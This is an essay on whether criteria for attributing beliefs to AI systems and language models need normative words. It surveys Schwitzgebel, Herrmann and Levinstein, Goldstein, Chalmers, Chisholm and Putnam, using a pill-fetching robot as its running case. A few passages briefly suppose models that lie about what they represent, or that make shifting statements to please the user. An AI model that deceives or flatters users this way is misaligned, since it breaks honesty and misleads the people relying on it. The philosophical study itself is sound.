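# Can dispositional criteria for attributing beliefs to AI systems be stated without normative vocabulary?

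## What is a dispositional criterion for belief, and what would make its wording normative?

A dispositional criterion for belief is a condition for having a belief, stated in terms of what the believer would do, say, infer or experience in given circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case, which includes believing that a coffee mug is on the desk as well as believing a creed. Dispositional criteria are attractive for judging whether a robot or a language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) believes anything, because an observer can apply them by observing its behavior, without first settling what goes on inside it.

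Careful statements of dispositional criteria for belief contain exceptions. For example, a machine that believes something will act on it unless its motors have failed, or unless there is reason to think otherwise. The part of a criterion that names these exceptions is a defeating clause. When one of them applies, a system's failure to show the disposition doesn't count against its having the belief. The word "reason" in the second exception seems to be about what someone *ought* to believe. If the criterion can't be stated without that word, then whether a machine has a belief depends partly on a judgement about how it ought to think.

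### Dispositions

A fragile glass would break if someone struck it, and it is fragile even if no one ever does. Philosophers call the blow the stimulus and the breaking the manifestation, and the simplest account of dispositions links the two in a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) discusses a version in which a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to obtain.

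This account has well-known counterexamples. If the glass is wrapped in packing material, it will survive the blow, though it seems as fragile as ever. The packing *masks* the disposition, which means it stops the blow from breaking the glass but leaves the glass itself unchanged. The philosopher C. B. Martin described a different kind of counterexample. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. If a device senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire dead just before contact, the conditional is false of the wire, even though the wire was live until the test. The device, called a fink, removes the disposition itself.

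David Lewis repaired the account against finks by adding that the object must keep, for long enough, the internal property that underlies the disposition. This does not help with masks, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure and still does not break. Some philosophers defend the simple account by arguing that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck *without packing*, not whenever it is struck. Either way, a full statement of what the glass would do has to mention the packing. The need for exceptions is therefore not peculiar to minds, and it arises for fragility even though nobody supposes that fragility depends on what glass ought to do.

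### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) pointed out that many dispositions, unlike brittleness, show themselves in many different ways. A hard object resists deformation, but it also gives out a sharp sound when struck, hurts whoever bumps into it and makes a ball bounce. Ryle thought belief was like hardness in this respect. A man who believes that the earth is round need not keep telling himself so. The many and varied other things he infers, imagines, says and does would satisfy an observer that he believes it. Saying that something is true is also not enough to show belief. Ryle's skater repeatedly says that the ice will hold, but he shows his doubts by keeping to the edge of the pond and calling his children away from the middle.

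A disposition can show itself in many different ways without being mysterious. Daniel Dennett's essay *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* gives a bank balance as an everyday example. The bank is disposed to honour payments up to a certain sum, to charge at a certain rate, to dispense notes from its machines, and so on through an indefinitely large set of connected conditionals.

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle also contrasted "believe" with "know". He held that to know something is to be equipped to get it right, whereas to believe it is only to tend to act and react in certain ways, and that this tendency may be stupid, fanatical or the product of a trick. A robot must therefore be right about where the pills are to know where they are, but not to have a belief about it. So if the criterion for belief has a normative element, the verb "believe" does not make it obvious.

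*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) gives the fullest modern version of the view. On this account, each belief has a *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with it. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, these include behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. They also include phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at an empty shelf. Cognitive dispositions lead to further mental states, such as the conclusion that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough, and how close the match must be depends on why someone is asking.

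This allows for in-between cases. Schwitzgebel's Ellen sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when speaking of a man. Schwitzgebel holds that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she *really* believes.

The dispositions in the account hold only *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal", and this clause leaves the other things unspecified. Schwitzgebel also thinks that the stereotypes capture both what believers usually do and how people think one another ought to think, feel and behave. A norm could therefore enter a criterion through the clause, or earlier, when somebody decides which dispositions belong in the stereotype, so rewording the clause would not remove any norms in the stereotype.

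Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role between inputs, other states and behaviour. Similarly, what makes something a hard drive is what it does in a computer, whether it works by magnetism or by lasers. A plain dispositional view characterises a belief only by what it would bring about. Functionalists usually include what typically causes it as well. For example, seeing a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats dispositionalism as a limiting case of functionalism that leaves out these causes. Many functionalists also aim to define all mental states together in terms of physical inputs and outputs, using a device called the Ramsey sentence.

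Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Dennett. Interpretationists and dispositionalists both look at patterns of action rather than inner machinery, but they disagree about what makes an attribution correct. A plain dispositionalist can compare a system with the stereotype for one belief at a time, whereas an interpreter assigns beliefs and desires together to make sense of the behaviour as a whole. If two incompatible interpretations do this equally well, there may be no fact about which is right.

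### A robot and a second drawer

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* provides aLconvenient test case in a nursing robot that enters a patient's room to fetch pills. It is natural to say that the robot believes the pills are in the second drawer if it goes straight there, but not if it has to search the room. Suppose somebody moves the pills while the robot is away. At pill time it still heads for the second drawer, and people would explain this by saying that it *thinks* the pills are there. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether anybody has moved them or calls for help, rather than holding out an empty hand to the patient.

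A first criterion, with no hedges at all, might run as follows. The robot believes that the pills are in the second drawer if and only if:

- whenever it sets out to fetch the pills, it goes to the second drawer;
- whenever someone asks it where the pills are, it answers that they are in the second drawer;
- whenever it works out something that depends on where the pills are, it draws the conclusions that follow from their being in the second drawer (that it will need the key, for example, if that drawer is locked).

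The list omits phenomenal dispositions because nobody knows whether such a robot would feel surprise or anything else. It is therefore, strictly, a criterion for what Schwitzgebel calls belief*, a belief-like pattern of dispositions defined without reference to consciousness.

### Normative words, normative facts and intentional words

Normative vocabulary consists of words used to say what someone ought to do or believe, or that something is justified, correct, rational or a good reason. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, gives "warranted" and "a reason to" as examples. A word can be normative in one sentence and not in another. "Reason" refers to a cause in "the reason the robot stopped was a flat battery", but it is used to judge evidence in "the robot has good reason to doubt the label".

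Intentional vocabulary is a different class. It consists of words for mental states that are *about* something, such as "believes", "wants" and "intends". The two classes overlap in many ordinary sentences, which makes it easy to take them for one, but a clause can contain either sort of word without the other. Here are four clauses that someone might add to the robot's criterion:

| Defeating clause | Normative? | Intentional? |
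|---|---|---|
| unless the battery is below ten volts | no | no |
| unless the robot wants to hide the pills from a visitor | no | yes |
| unless opening the drawer would be wrong | yes | no |
| unless the robot has a justified suspicion that the pills have moved | yes | yes |

"Wants" describes a state of the robot without evaluating whether the robot ought to be in it, whereas "justified" evaluates the suspicion. Anyone who objects to the last clause should therefore specify which word they object to, because deleting "justified" still leaves "suspicion".

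Someone who says that belief does not require norms may have any of three projects in mind, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others. The first, *rewording*, is to state the criterion without normative vocabulary. The second, about the *facts*, is to show that whatever makes the criterion true of a system is not itself normative. The third, *reduction*, is to remove the intentional vocabulary as well.

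Gibbard's position shows how a concept could be normative even if the facts it describes are all natural. Paul Boghossian finds it surprising at first sight that Gibbard calls meaning normative while holding that all facts rest on natural ones. The two claims are compatible if the first is about a concept and not the world. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Meaning and Normativity*, a review of Gibbard's book of that name, explains that on the stronger of his two theses any acceptable definition of meaning must contain "ought", and it treats this as a claim about the concept's content. Gibbard is writing about meaning, but one could take the same line on belief. On that view, no rewording could remove "ought" from a definition of belief, even though the robot's wiring and history are natural facts and supply everything that makes it a believer.

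A criterion may also depend on a norm even if its wording contains no normative words. Suppose a hospital replaces "unless the robot has good reason to think the pills have moved" with "unless the robot has received a message of a type on list L". The new clause has no normative words, but someone had to write list L. If its entries have nothing in common except that each is a good reason to think the pills have moved, a critic can fairly say that the criterion still relies on a norm to select the messages. The critic could be wrong, because a non-normative description may pick out the same messages, but showing that one exists takes further argument.

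How much there is to show about the facts behind a criterion also depends on a dispute in metaethics, the study of what normative claims are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* distinguishes cognitivists, who hold that normative facts make normative statements true or false, from non-cognitivists, who deny that such statements are factual. For a non-cognitivist, there are no normative facts behind the criterion, even if its wording is left unchanged.

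Reduction has its own large literature. Brandom (2001), in *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, describes a family of research programmes, mainly those of Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, that try to give sufficient conditions for a state to represent something without using intentional or semantic terms. Schwitzgebel quotes a similar standard from the functionalist Sydney Shoemaker, that a functional definition in the strong sense contains no mental terms. Neither standard excludes normative words as such. A definition that spoke of the robot's camera working *as it should* would pass Shoemaker's test. Brandom, for one, accepts the use of normative terms to explain intentionality. Laurier discusses an argument that philosophers may use normative concepts freely in explaining meaning and intentionality, much as they use concepts of possibility and necessity, and objects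 that they would still need to explain how normative concepts work.

The robot's unhedged criterion contains no normative words, so it succeeds as a rewording. It is barely a start on a reduction, because "asks", "answers" and "draws the conclusions" all refer to states or acts that are about something. Whether dispositional criteria need normative vocabulary is a question about rewording, so an answer can still use "wants" and "believes".

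### What would count as success

A statement of the criterion in non-normative words is easy to produce if nothing else matters. Four tests make it harder.

The criterion must *fit the cases*. It must apply to a robot that heads for the second drawer after somebody has moved the pills, because that robot still has a belief about where the pills are, though a false one. It must exclude a robot that reaches the second drawer only because it opens every drawer in turn.

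A reworded criterion must *not be circular*, though how strictly this applies depends on the project's aim. Roderick Chisholm objected that early dispositional accounts use other beliefs to define belief. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and does not want to get wet. Schwitzgebel replies that this is circular only for someone who hopes to eliminate talk of belief altogether. An account of when a system has a particular belief may mention other beliefs. That reply is good enough for a rewording, but it does not cover a clause that relies on the very belief at issue, such as "unless the robot has stopped believing that the pills are there", or one that restates the norm in other words, such as "unless the belief is no longer appropriate".

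The criterion must be *usable on a system unlike us*. Schwitzgebel argues that an account of belief should not depend on contingent details of human architecture, since it may have to cover AI systems and aliens. The criterion's exceptions should not depend on those details either. "Unless asleep, drunk or at gunpoint" works well enough for people but does not cover a robot whose speech software has crashed. A tester must also be able to tell whether an exception applies without first deciding whether the system has the belief.

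Finally, it must *not be empty*. One could protect the criterion from every counterexample by adding "unless something prevents it", but Schwitzgebel notes that some would consider this cheating. With that clause, even a brick believes that the pills are in the second drawer, because it would fetch them if its lack of wheels, motors and a processor did not prevent it. Each exception that saves a true attribution also removes a case in which the criterion could have turned out false, so improving the criterion's fit also brings it closer to being empty.

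The unhedged criterion for the robot is not empty and does not mention the belief it defines, but a robot can hold the belief without meeting the criterion. A robot with a seized wheel does not go to the drawer, and a robot told to keep the location from visitors does not give them the answer. If a nurse tells the robot that the pills are now in the cupboard and then asks where they are, a sensible robot will say "in the cupboard", although it believed they were in the second drawer until the nurse told it otherwise.

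## Which criteria have been proposed for AI systems, and where do they make exceptions?

The robot's criterion needs two kinds of exception. An *interference exception* covers cases such as the seized wheel, in which the robot keeps the belief but something blocks the behaviour. An *evidence exception* covers cases such as the nurse's correction, in which the robot gives up the belief. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for whether language models, or agents built from them, have beliefs. All of these criteria contain hedges, but very few of the hedges begin with "unless". Most are adverbs such as "consistently" or adjectives such as "suitable", and it takes some work to see which cases they exempt.

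A hedge is *statistical* if it concerns how often, how steadily or how closely something happens. It is *intentional* if it contains intentional vocabulary, and *possibly normative* if at least one natural reading of it is normative. The last label includes "possibly" because many of these words also have a non-normative reading.

### Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel wrote his conditions for belief* with language models in mind. Let P be any proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A model might have the belief* that P if:

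- it would "consistently" output P, or text of similar content, when someone asks it directly about P;
- it would "frequently" output P when P is relevant to other text that it is producing;
- it would "rarely" output the negation of P, or text that readers would take for a claim of ignorance if a human had written it, and would rarely deny anything that "straightforwardly" follows from P given its other beliefs*;
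- when P and its other beliefs* "straightforwardly" imply a further proposition Q, and the truth of Q matters to the text it is about to produce, it will "commonly" output Q or enter a state that makes outputting Q easier later;
- these dispositions are "relatively stable, unless new evidence against the truth of P is presented".

The stability condition is the only one in the list with an "unless" clause, which makes an exception for evidence. Suppose a user pastes in a news report that France has moved its capital to Lyon, and the model starts to answer "Lyon". Without the exception, the switch would count as instability, and so would count against the claim that the model ever had the belief* about Paris. The exception prevents this, but it doesn't cover a model that switches to "Lyon" because the user typed the question in capital letters.

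To tell these cases apart, a tester has to know what counts as evidence. The clause is normative if evidence against P means whatever *ought* to lower confidence in P. If it means whatever *does* lower the model's confidence, the clause is not normative, but it would also excuse the switch caused by capital letters. Schwitzgebel does not choose between these readings or offer a third.

The qualifier "straightforwardly" means that a model need not draw remote consequences of what it believes*. A model that believes* the axioms of arithmetic, for example, need not output every theorem. The word could refer to the number of steps in an inference or to how many people would make the inference unprompted, and neither reading is normative. It could also refer to the inferences that a competent reasoner ought to make, which would make it normative.

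None of the five conditions mentions interference. A model whose operator has instructed it never to name capital cities would fail the first. Schwitzgebel leaves such cases to his general ceteris paribus clause, which he explains as "all else being equal or normal, absent countervailing influences". He also discusses a person who is inwardly sure of something and does nothing to show it. He expects most people still to ascribe the belief if paralysis "excuses" the lack of behaviour, but expects their intuitions to collapse or diverge if nothing excuses it. He puts "excused" in quotation marks, but the word is commonly used to talk about what people owe one another, and he does not list what counts as an excuse.

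Schwitzgebel doesn't list it because, on his view, no finite list can specify all the dispositions that make up a belief. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will normally refuse to wear them, but might put on a pair to repel an unwanted suitor. Schwitzgebel counts the disposition to wear them in that situation as part of having the belief, not merely as a lapse that the belief can survive. Ordinary speakers can keep producing cases like this, so no written criterion will contain them all.

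He also thinks that the imprecision of the five conditions is "a feature, not a bug". Concepts for personality traits have fuzzy borders too, and applying them takes expertise. He recommends attributing a belief* whenever the attribution is good enough for the purpose. This is sensible advice for practical purposes, such as predicting whether a hospital robot will find the pills, but it is less helpful for finding out whether the criterion depends on norms, because the expert's judgement could itself depend on an unstated norm.

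The conditions do exclude some systems. Schwitzgebel questioned the models of March 2025, which newer models have since replaced. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and gave both iron and cobalt the atomic number 27. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes eggs to waffles, and sometimes would not choose. He concluded that these models probably had no beliefs* on those matters, though he found that models of the time answered very consistently about Paris. No exception applied, because nobody had given the models new evidence and nothing had blocked their output.

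### Standards for what is inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that stable beliefs can be found in a language model from its behaviour alone. Economists can measure a person's confidence by offering bets, but a language model cannot receive winnings and may have no preference for them. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter all of the model's internal activity. They can train a *probe*, a small separate program that takes this activity as input and estimates whether the model is treating a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as belief-like.

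The first is *accuracy*. The probe's readings must be "reasonably accurate" on sentences about which one would expect the model to have true beliefs. "Reasonably" here just means "fairly", which isn't normative, and there are standard ways to measure accuracy. For example, if the representation gives a degree of confidence x in a sentence, the Brier score assigns a penalty of (1 − x)² when the sentence is true and x² when it is false. For a confidence of 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 if the sentence is true and 0.81 if it is false.

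The choice of sentences is harder to describe without normative vocabulary. Herrmann and Levinstein want sentences on which testers are confident that the model "will or should have true beliefs", given its training data. "Should" may express a prediction, as in "the parcel should arrive by Friday", or it may mean that the data would make any other belief a mistake.

They considered requiring *reasonable* beliefs instead of true ones. They grant that this might be more appealing philosophically, because whoever controls a model's training data could trick it into having terrible beliefs. They decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test (which falsehoods should a model believe after reading most of the good text on the internet?) and because true beliefs explain successful performance. So they removed a normative term for practical reasons, but as a result a model trained on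 consistent falsehoods could fail the accuracy standard while having plenty of beliefs. They bring the term back as an exception in a footnote, which allows that "a reasonableness criterion might be more worthwhile" for models trained on specially curated or synthetic data.

*Coherence* means that the beliefs are "logically consistent or near enough", or, for degrees of confidence, that they obey the axioms of probability. It also means that the probe gives the same reading when someone rephrases a sentence, and that it works on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". None of this wording is normative. But one reason Herrmann and Levinstein give for requiring coherence is that a belief representation should approximate the best account of *rational* degrees of belief. As with the hospital's list of messages, a norm may have guided the choice of a standard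 that is stated without mentioning that norm.

*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across subjects, such as sentences about cities and sentences about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement because its purpose is to make the representation useful to people studying the model.

The standard closest to a dispositional criterion is *use*. The model must "tend to use" the representation "in a role appropriate for belief" when computing its output. In the paper's example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple before going out in the rain. A researcher shifts the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now chooses the newspaper, that is some evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

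This approach needs fewer interference exceptions than a criterion based on answers. A model that lies about P may still rely on its representation of P to lie effectively, and under the use standard that reliance can count in favour of attributing the belief. But the criterion then depends more heavily on what "appropriate for belief" means. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that better beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, though the two will produce quite different text. To judge whether a representation has the appropriate role, a tester must therefore know a good deal about what the model is trying to do, and Herrmann and Levinstein concede that the overall algorithm of a language model is still opaque.

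The four standards contain no evidence exception, because they apply to a model at a single time and do not require its beliefs to last. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that people's beliefs change in a "somewhat predictable and reasonable way", and they give the standard Bayesian rule as the best example. On this rule, someone who learns E and nothing stronger should move to the confidence that they previously had in each proposition *conditional on* E:

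P₁(A) = P₀(A | E)

The equation contains no normative words, though the claim that people *should* follow it does. Herrmann and Levinstein chose not to include it or any similar rule in their standards, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality constrains belief across time at all.

### Dispositions to act

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply dispositional tests to *language agents*, which are programs that give a language model a memory, goals and the ability to plan. Their main example is a group of agents in Smallville, a simulated town that other researchers built in 2023. Each agent keeps a "memory stream", a file of sentences recording its observations and plans.

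They describe dispositionalism in general as the view that to believe that P is to have a "suitable suite of dispositions" across a range of actual and possible circumstances. *Narrow* versions leave out phenomenal dispositions, and *wide* versions such as Schwitzgebel's include them. They take the details of the narrow view from two older definitions. On Robert Stalnaker's definition, one believes P if one is disposed to do what "would tend to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are", in a world where P and one's other beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that someone believes a thing if and only if, "under certain agent-centered circumstances" and external ones, they are disposed to act as if it were so.

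Stalnaker's definition handles some interference without an exception. If the nursing robot wants to keep a visitor away from the pills, saying nothing about the second drawer tends to satisfy that desire in a world where the pills are in that drawer. Its silence therefore fits the belief that they are there. The definition doesn't need to add "unless it wants to hide the pills" because it already uses the intentional word "desires". The definition is less help with the seized wheel. "Would tend to" qualifies how well an action works, and here the robot is not acting at all. Whether the definition still attributes the belief depends on whether a robot with a seized wheel is still *disposed* to go to the drawer, which is the problem of the packed glass again. Marcus's "certain circumstances" could exclude the seized wheel, but only because the phrase leaves the circumstances unspecified, so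 a philosopher can fill them in later as needed.

In Smallville, the best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence expressing P in its memory stream. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this state comes with "the right kinds of" dispositions. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that all viable narrow theories imply that language agents have beliefs. Because nothing goes wrong in the party example, it doesn't test what "suitable" or "right" requires. Neither word has to be normative, since a key of the right kind for a lock is one that opens it. But anyone who uses these words has to specify what the dispositions must be right *for*, and "for satisfying the agent's desires" is a very different answer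 from "for a rational believer".

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models also have the dispositions to act that belief requires. They think the answer depends crucially on whether a model's outputs are "stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals". If they are, an interpretationist can take the model's desires to be the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs to be whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Coding agents that break a task into steps, run tests and change the plan when a test fails look like good candidates for this kind of explanation. But users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training and prompts may have left the agents with a patchwork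 of competing tendencies.

They consider instability potentially the most serious threat, because slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. They sketch two replies. The first is that each session is a separate agent, so a session that plays chess and one that writes poetry need not agree about anything. The second is that the model has a steady underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and its shifting statements are lies. Both replies work as exceptions, although neither appears in the criterion. On the first, disagreement between sessions is no longer inconsistency within one system. On the second, the model's answers are a case of interference, and its beliefs could still be stable.

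These replies need limits. Without them, a critic could treat every output as the work of a new agent, and no system would ever count as unstable. Goldstein and Levinstein present the replies as ideas to develop and call for more tests of how stable the outputs are. For now, whoever decides what is "best explained" has to set the limits by judgement.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that uses openly normative vocabulary. Helton's premises are that you have a belief only if you are *obligated* to change it in response to strong counter-evidence, and that you are obligated to do something only if you are able to do it. It follows that a state a system cannot revise in response to evidence is not a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this does not rule out language models, because models respond to examples and corrections within a conversation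 even though their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while people use them.

The "unless" in Schwitzgebel's stability condition only stops a change of mind prompted by evidence from counting against the belief*. It does not require any change, so a robot that goes on saying "in the second drawer" after the nurse has shown it the empty drawer still meets the condition. Under Helton's premise, that robot is obliged to revise, and if it cannot, she would deny that it believed anything in the first place. A non-normative substitute for "evidence" might therefore be good enough for one of these conditions but not the other.

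### Being interpretable as believing

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the models people talk to are "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they really believe anything. A system quasi-believes something if it is "behaviorally interpretable as believing" it under an "appropriate interpretation scheme". Interpretationists use the same condition to define belief itself, but Chalmers only stipulates it as the meaning of his new term.

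Before this term was introduced, Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used the corresponding notion of a "generalized" attitude, which does not require a mind. Even a thermostat may have one, since it represents the present temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. The paper also links such states to action through the principle that a system desires p, "roughly", when it acts in a way that will bring p about if its beliefs are true. Chalmers thinks some version of this principle is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are, so even an AI system with a very strange psychology could not depart from it altogether.

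He allows for interference when he applies quasi-belief to an example. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful and quasi-desires to be as helpful as possible, then "other things being equal" it will give that solution. He does not specify the other things. He does address inconsistency, saying that "a core of consistency" is enough for interpretation to begin and that a model lacks quasi-beliefs on subjects where its behaviour is too erratic.

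The criterion depends mostly on what "appropriate" means. A robot that heads for the second drawer can be interpreted as believing that the pills are there and wanting to fetch them, or equally as believing that they are in the first drawer and wanting to avoid them. An appropriate scheme has to reject the second interpretation, at least until the robot does something to support it. The reason could be that the first interpretation predicts the robot's behaviour better, which is a statistical matter, or that it portrays the robot as more rational, which sounds like a norm.

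Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, suggests that there may be no single norm for attributing beliefs. He argues that in practice people attribute beliefs by many different normative standards, so interpretationists must either stop claiming that belief is normative by nature or accept a list of alternative norms that varies with the context. If he is right, "appropriate" may mean different things in different uses of Chalmers's definition.

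The definition may also be too broad. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that one could say ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about its users. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that turned its users' remarks back into questions, and Congdon thinks it differs from a modern language model in kind, not just in degree. The objection has some force against the definition alone, but an interpretation scheme that requires enough consistency across enough subjects could exclude ELIZA.

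*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes another kind of exception. It defends the view that ordinary practice gives a "defeasible" basis for attributing beliefs to language models, meaning one that further information could overturn. If it turned out that a person in another room had been typing a chatbot's answers, for instance, that basis would be gone. This exception concerns when an observer may attribute a belief, whereas Schwitzgebel's "unless" is part of the conditions for having one.

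### Adverbs and exceptions

The table sorts the main hedges.

| Proposal | Statistical | Intentional | Possibly normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel | "consistently", "frequently", "rarely", "commonly", "relatively stable" | "given its other beliefs*" | "straightforwardly", "new evidence against the truth of P" |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | "reasonably accurate", "near enough", "tend to use" | "true beliefs" | "should", "appropriate for belief" |
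| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | "would tend to" (Stalnaker) | "one's desires, whatever they are" (Stalnaker) | "suitable", "right kinds of" |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | "stable enough" | "promoting goals" | "best explained" |
| Chalmers | "a core of consistency" | "interpretable as believing" | "appropriate interpretation scheme" |

The phrases "other things being equal" and Marcus's "certain circumstances" do not fit in any column, because they could be statistical, intentional or normative, depending on how someone specifies them.

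Only Schwitzgebel writes an exception for evidence into a criterion, and only he explicitly requires a particular belief to last. He covers interference with a general ceteris paribus remark. The rest of his list and much of Herrmann and Levinstein's make exceptions through adverbs and phrases of degree. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Goldstein and Levinstein, and Chalmers leave most exceptions to whoever judges what is suitable, best or appropriate.

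Statistical hedges such as "consistently" are the least likely to contain a norm, but they allow the wrong exceptions because they depend on how often the behaviour fails and not on why. A robot whose wheel seizes on one trip in a hundred still goes to the second drawer "consistently". A robot whose wheel has seized for good never goes there, so it fails the criterion, although it may have exactly the same belief about the pills. A robot that went to the wrong drawer on one trip in a hundred for no reason at all would meet it, as the first robot does. A judge who asks for the best explanation can get all three robots right, but the criterion then depends on the judge's standard for a good explanation.

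## Why do the criteria need exceptions, and are the exceptions normative?

The robot's unqualified criterion fails in the cases of the seized wheel and the nurse's correction, and adding words such as "consistently" does not properly deal with either. In the 1950s and 1960s, most philosophers gave up hope that a longer and more careful list of behaviour would need no exceptions, as critics of behaviourism showed how far a believer's actions depend on what else it believes and wants.

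### What a trip to the drawer shows

In *Perceiving*, Chisholm (1957) tested his version of Franz Brentano's thesis, which says that people can describe everything merely physical without intentional sentences, but cannot describe believing, wanting or expecting without them. He thought expectation offered the best hope of refuting the thesis because it is one of the simplest attitudes, so he tried to define it without mental words. On his definition, a person expects an event if they are in a bodily state that the event would fulfil, or that its failure to happen would disrupt. Fulfilment might be what psychologists call reinforcement, and disruption might be a kind of shock. The definition may even work for a dog that hears a bell and expects food.

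The definition doesn't work for Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, the meeting does not fulfil his bodily state. If he meets a stranger and takes her for his aunt, the meeting does fulfil it, although his aunt never came. The definition must therefore add that Jones *perceives* the woman to be his aunt. If he is at the railway station but thinks it is the bus terminal, meeting his aunt may surprise him, so the definition must also mention his beliefs about where he is. If he isn't concerned about her, he may feel nothing either way, so he must be *looking for* her, and he must not have found something that he wants more. Each addition handles one case but uses a word that Chisholm was trying to do without.

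The exceptions reintroduce intentional vocabulary but no normative vocabulary. For example, "unless Jones takes her for somebody else" describes how things seem to Jones, not whether he ought to have recognised her. Chisholm's argument is therefore a serious obstacle to reducing belief to non-intentional terms, but not to stating the criteria without normative words.

Peter Geach made a similar point in the same year, and Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, treats the two as a single objection. Someone who wants an ice-cream cone will grasp one only if she knows what it is, and she won't if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, or if she would rather not owe anyone a favour. *Is functionalism compatible with psychologism?* applies the objection to a belief much like the robot's. A person who believes there are cookies in the drawer will usually open it and eat them,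 but not if she also believes they are poisoned, or wants to lose weight. The conclusion is that no belief is stably associated with any set of behavioural dispositions.

The same problem arises for the nursing robot. Suppose that the cabinet has two drawers and that the robot must open one of them. What it does depends on a pair of states:

| | Wants to reach the pills | Wants to avoid the pills |
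|---|---|---|
| Believes they are in the first drawer | opens the first | opens the second |
| Believes they are in the second drawer | opens the second | opens the first |

A trip to the second drawer fits two of the four pairs. The robot may want the pills and believe they are in the second drawer, or want to avoid them and believe they are in the first. Defining belief and desire together does not by itself determine which pair the robot has. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini combine Stalnaker's definition of belief with a matching definition of desire, on which someone wants a thing if the actions they are disposed to take would tend to produce it if their beliefs were true. Both pairs satisfy both definitions, since if the pills really were in the first drawer, opening the second would be a good way to avoid them.

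More observation can help show what the robot believes and wants. If the cabinet had a third drawer, a robot that only wanted to avoid the first would have no reason to prefer the second to the third. So if it always opens the second, it probably wants what is inside. An observer can also tell the robot that the pills are now in the first drawer. A robot that wants the pills and thought they were in the second will switch to the first, whereas one that wants to avoid them and already thought they were in the first will not.

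But a sceptic can imagine a robot that also reverses every message. When it hears "first drawer", it comes to believe that the pills are in the second, and it wants to avoid them, so it opens the first. With two drawers, this robot always opens the one an ordinary robot would. To rule it out, an observer has to assume something about how the robot's beliefs respond to evidence, such as that it generally believes what people tell it. A rule about evidence could be normative in a way that "wants" and "takes" are not.

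### Hidden pain and hidden belief

By the 1960s, behaviourists no longer tried to translate talk about pain into talk about behaviour, but they still held that the meaning of "pain" guarantees some connection between pain and behaviour, such as that people in pain *normally* wince or complain. Putnam (1965) argued in *Brains and Behavior* that even this weaker claim is false.

Putnam first imagined a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone does but have trained themselves not to scream, flinch, sweat or show any other involuntary sign of it. If asked, they will calmly say that they are in agony. A behaviourist can still point to these reports, so Putnam then imagined "super-super-spartans", who do not even talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that the pain is intolerable and that screaming would disgrace the family,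 but show no sign of either thought. Putnam concluded that "X has a pain" alone does not imply any statement about behaviour, even one qualified with "normally" or "probably", because pain produces behaviour only in combination with beliefs, desires and ideals.

A behaviourist may reply that nobody could test whether such people feel pain. Putnam answered that overt behaviour is not the only evidence. Scientists might find waves from human brains, learn to decode them into unspoken thoughts, and then find that the same method decodes the super-super-spartans' waves into coherent complaints. Researchers who train probes on the internal activity of language models are looking for roughly this kind of evidence.

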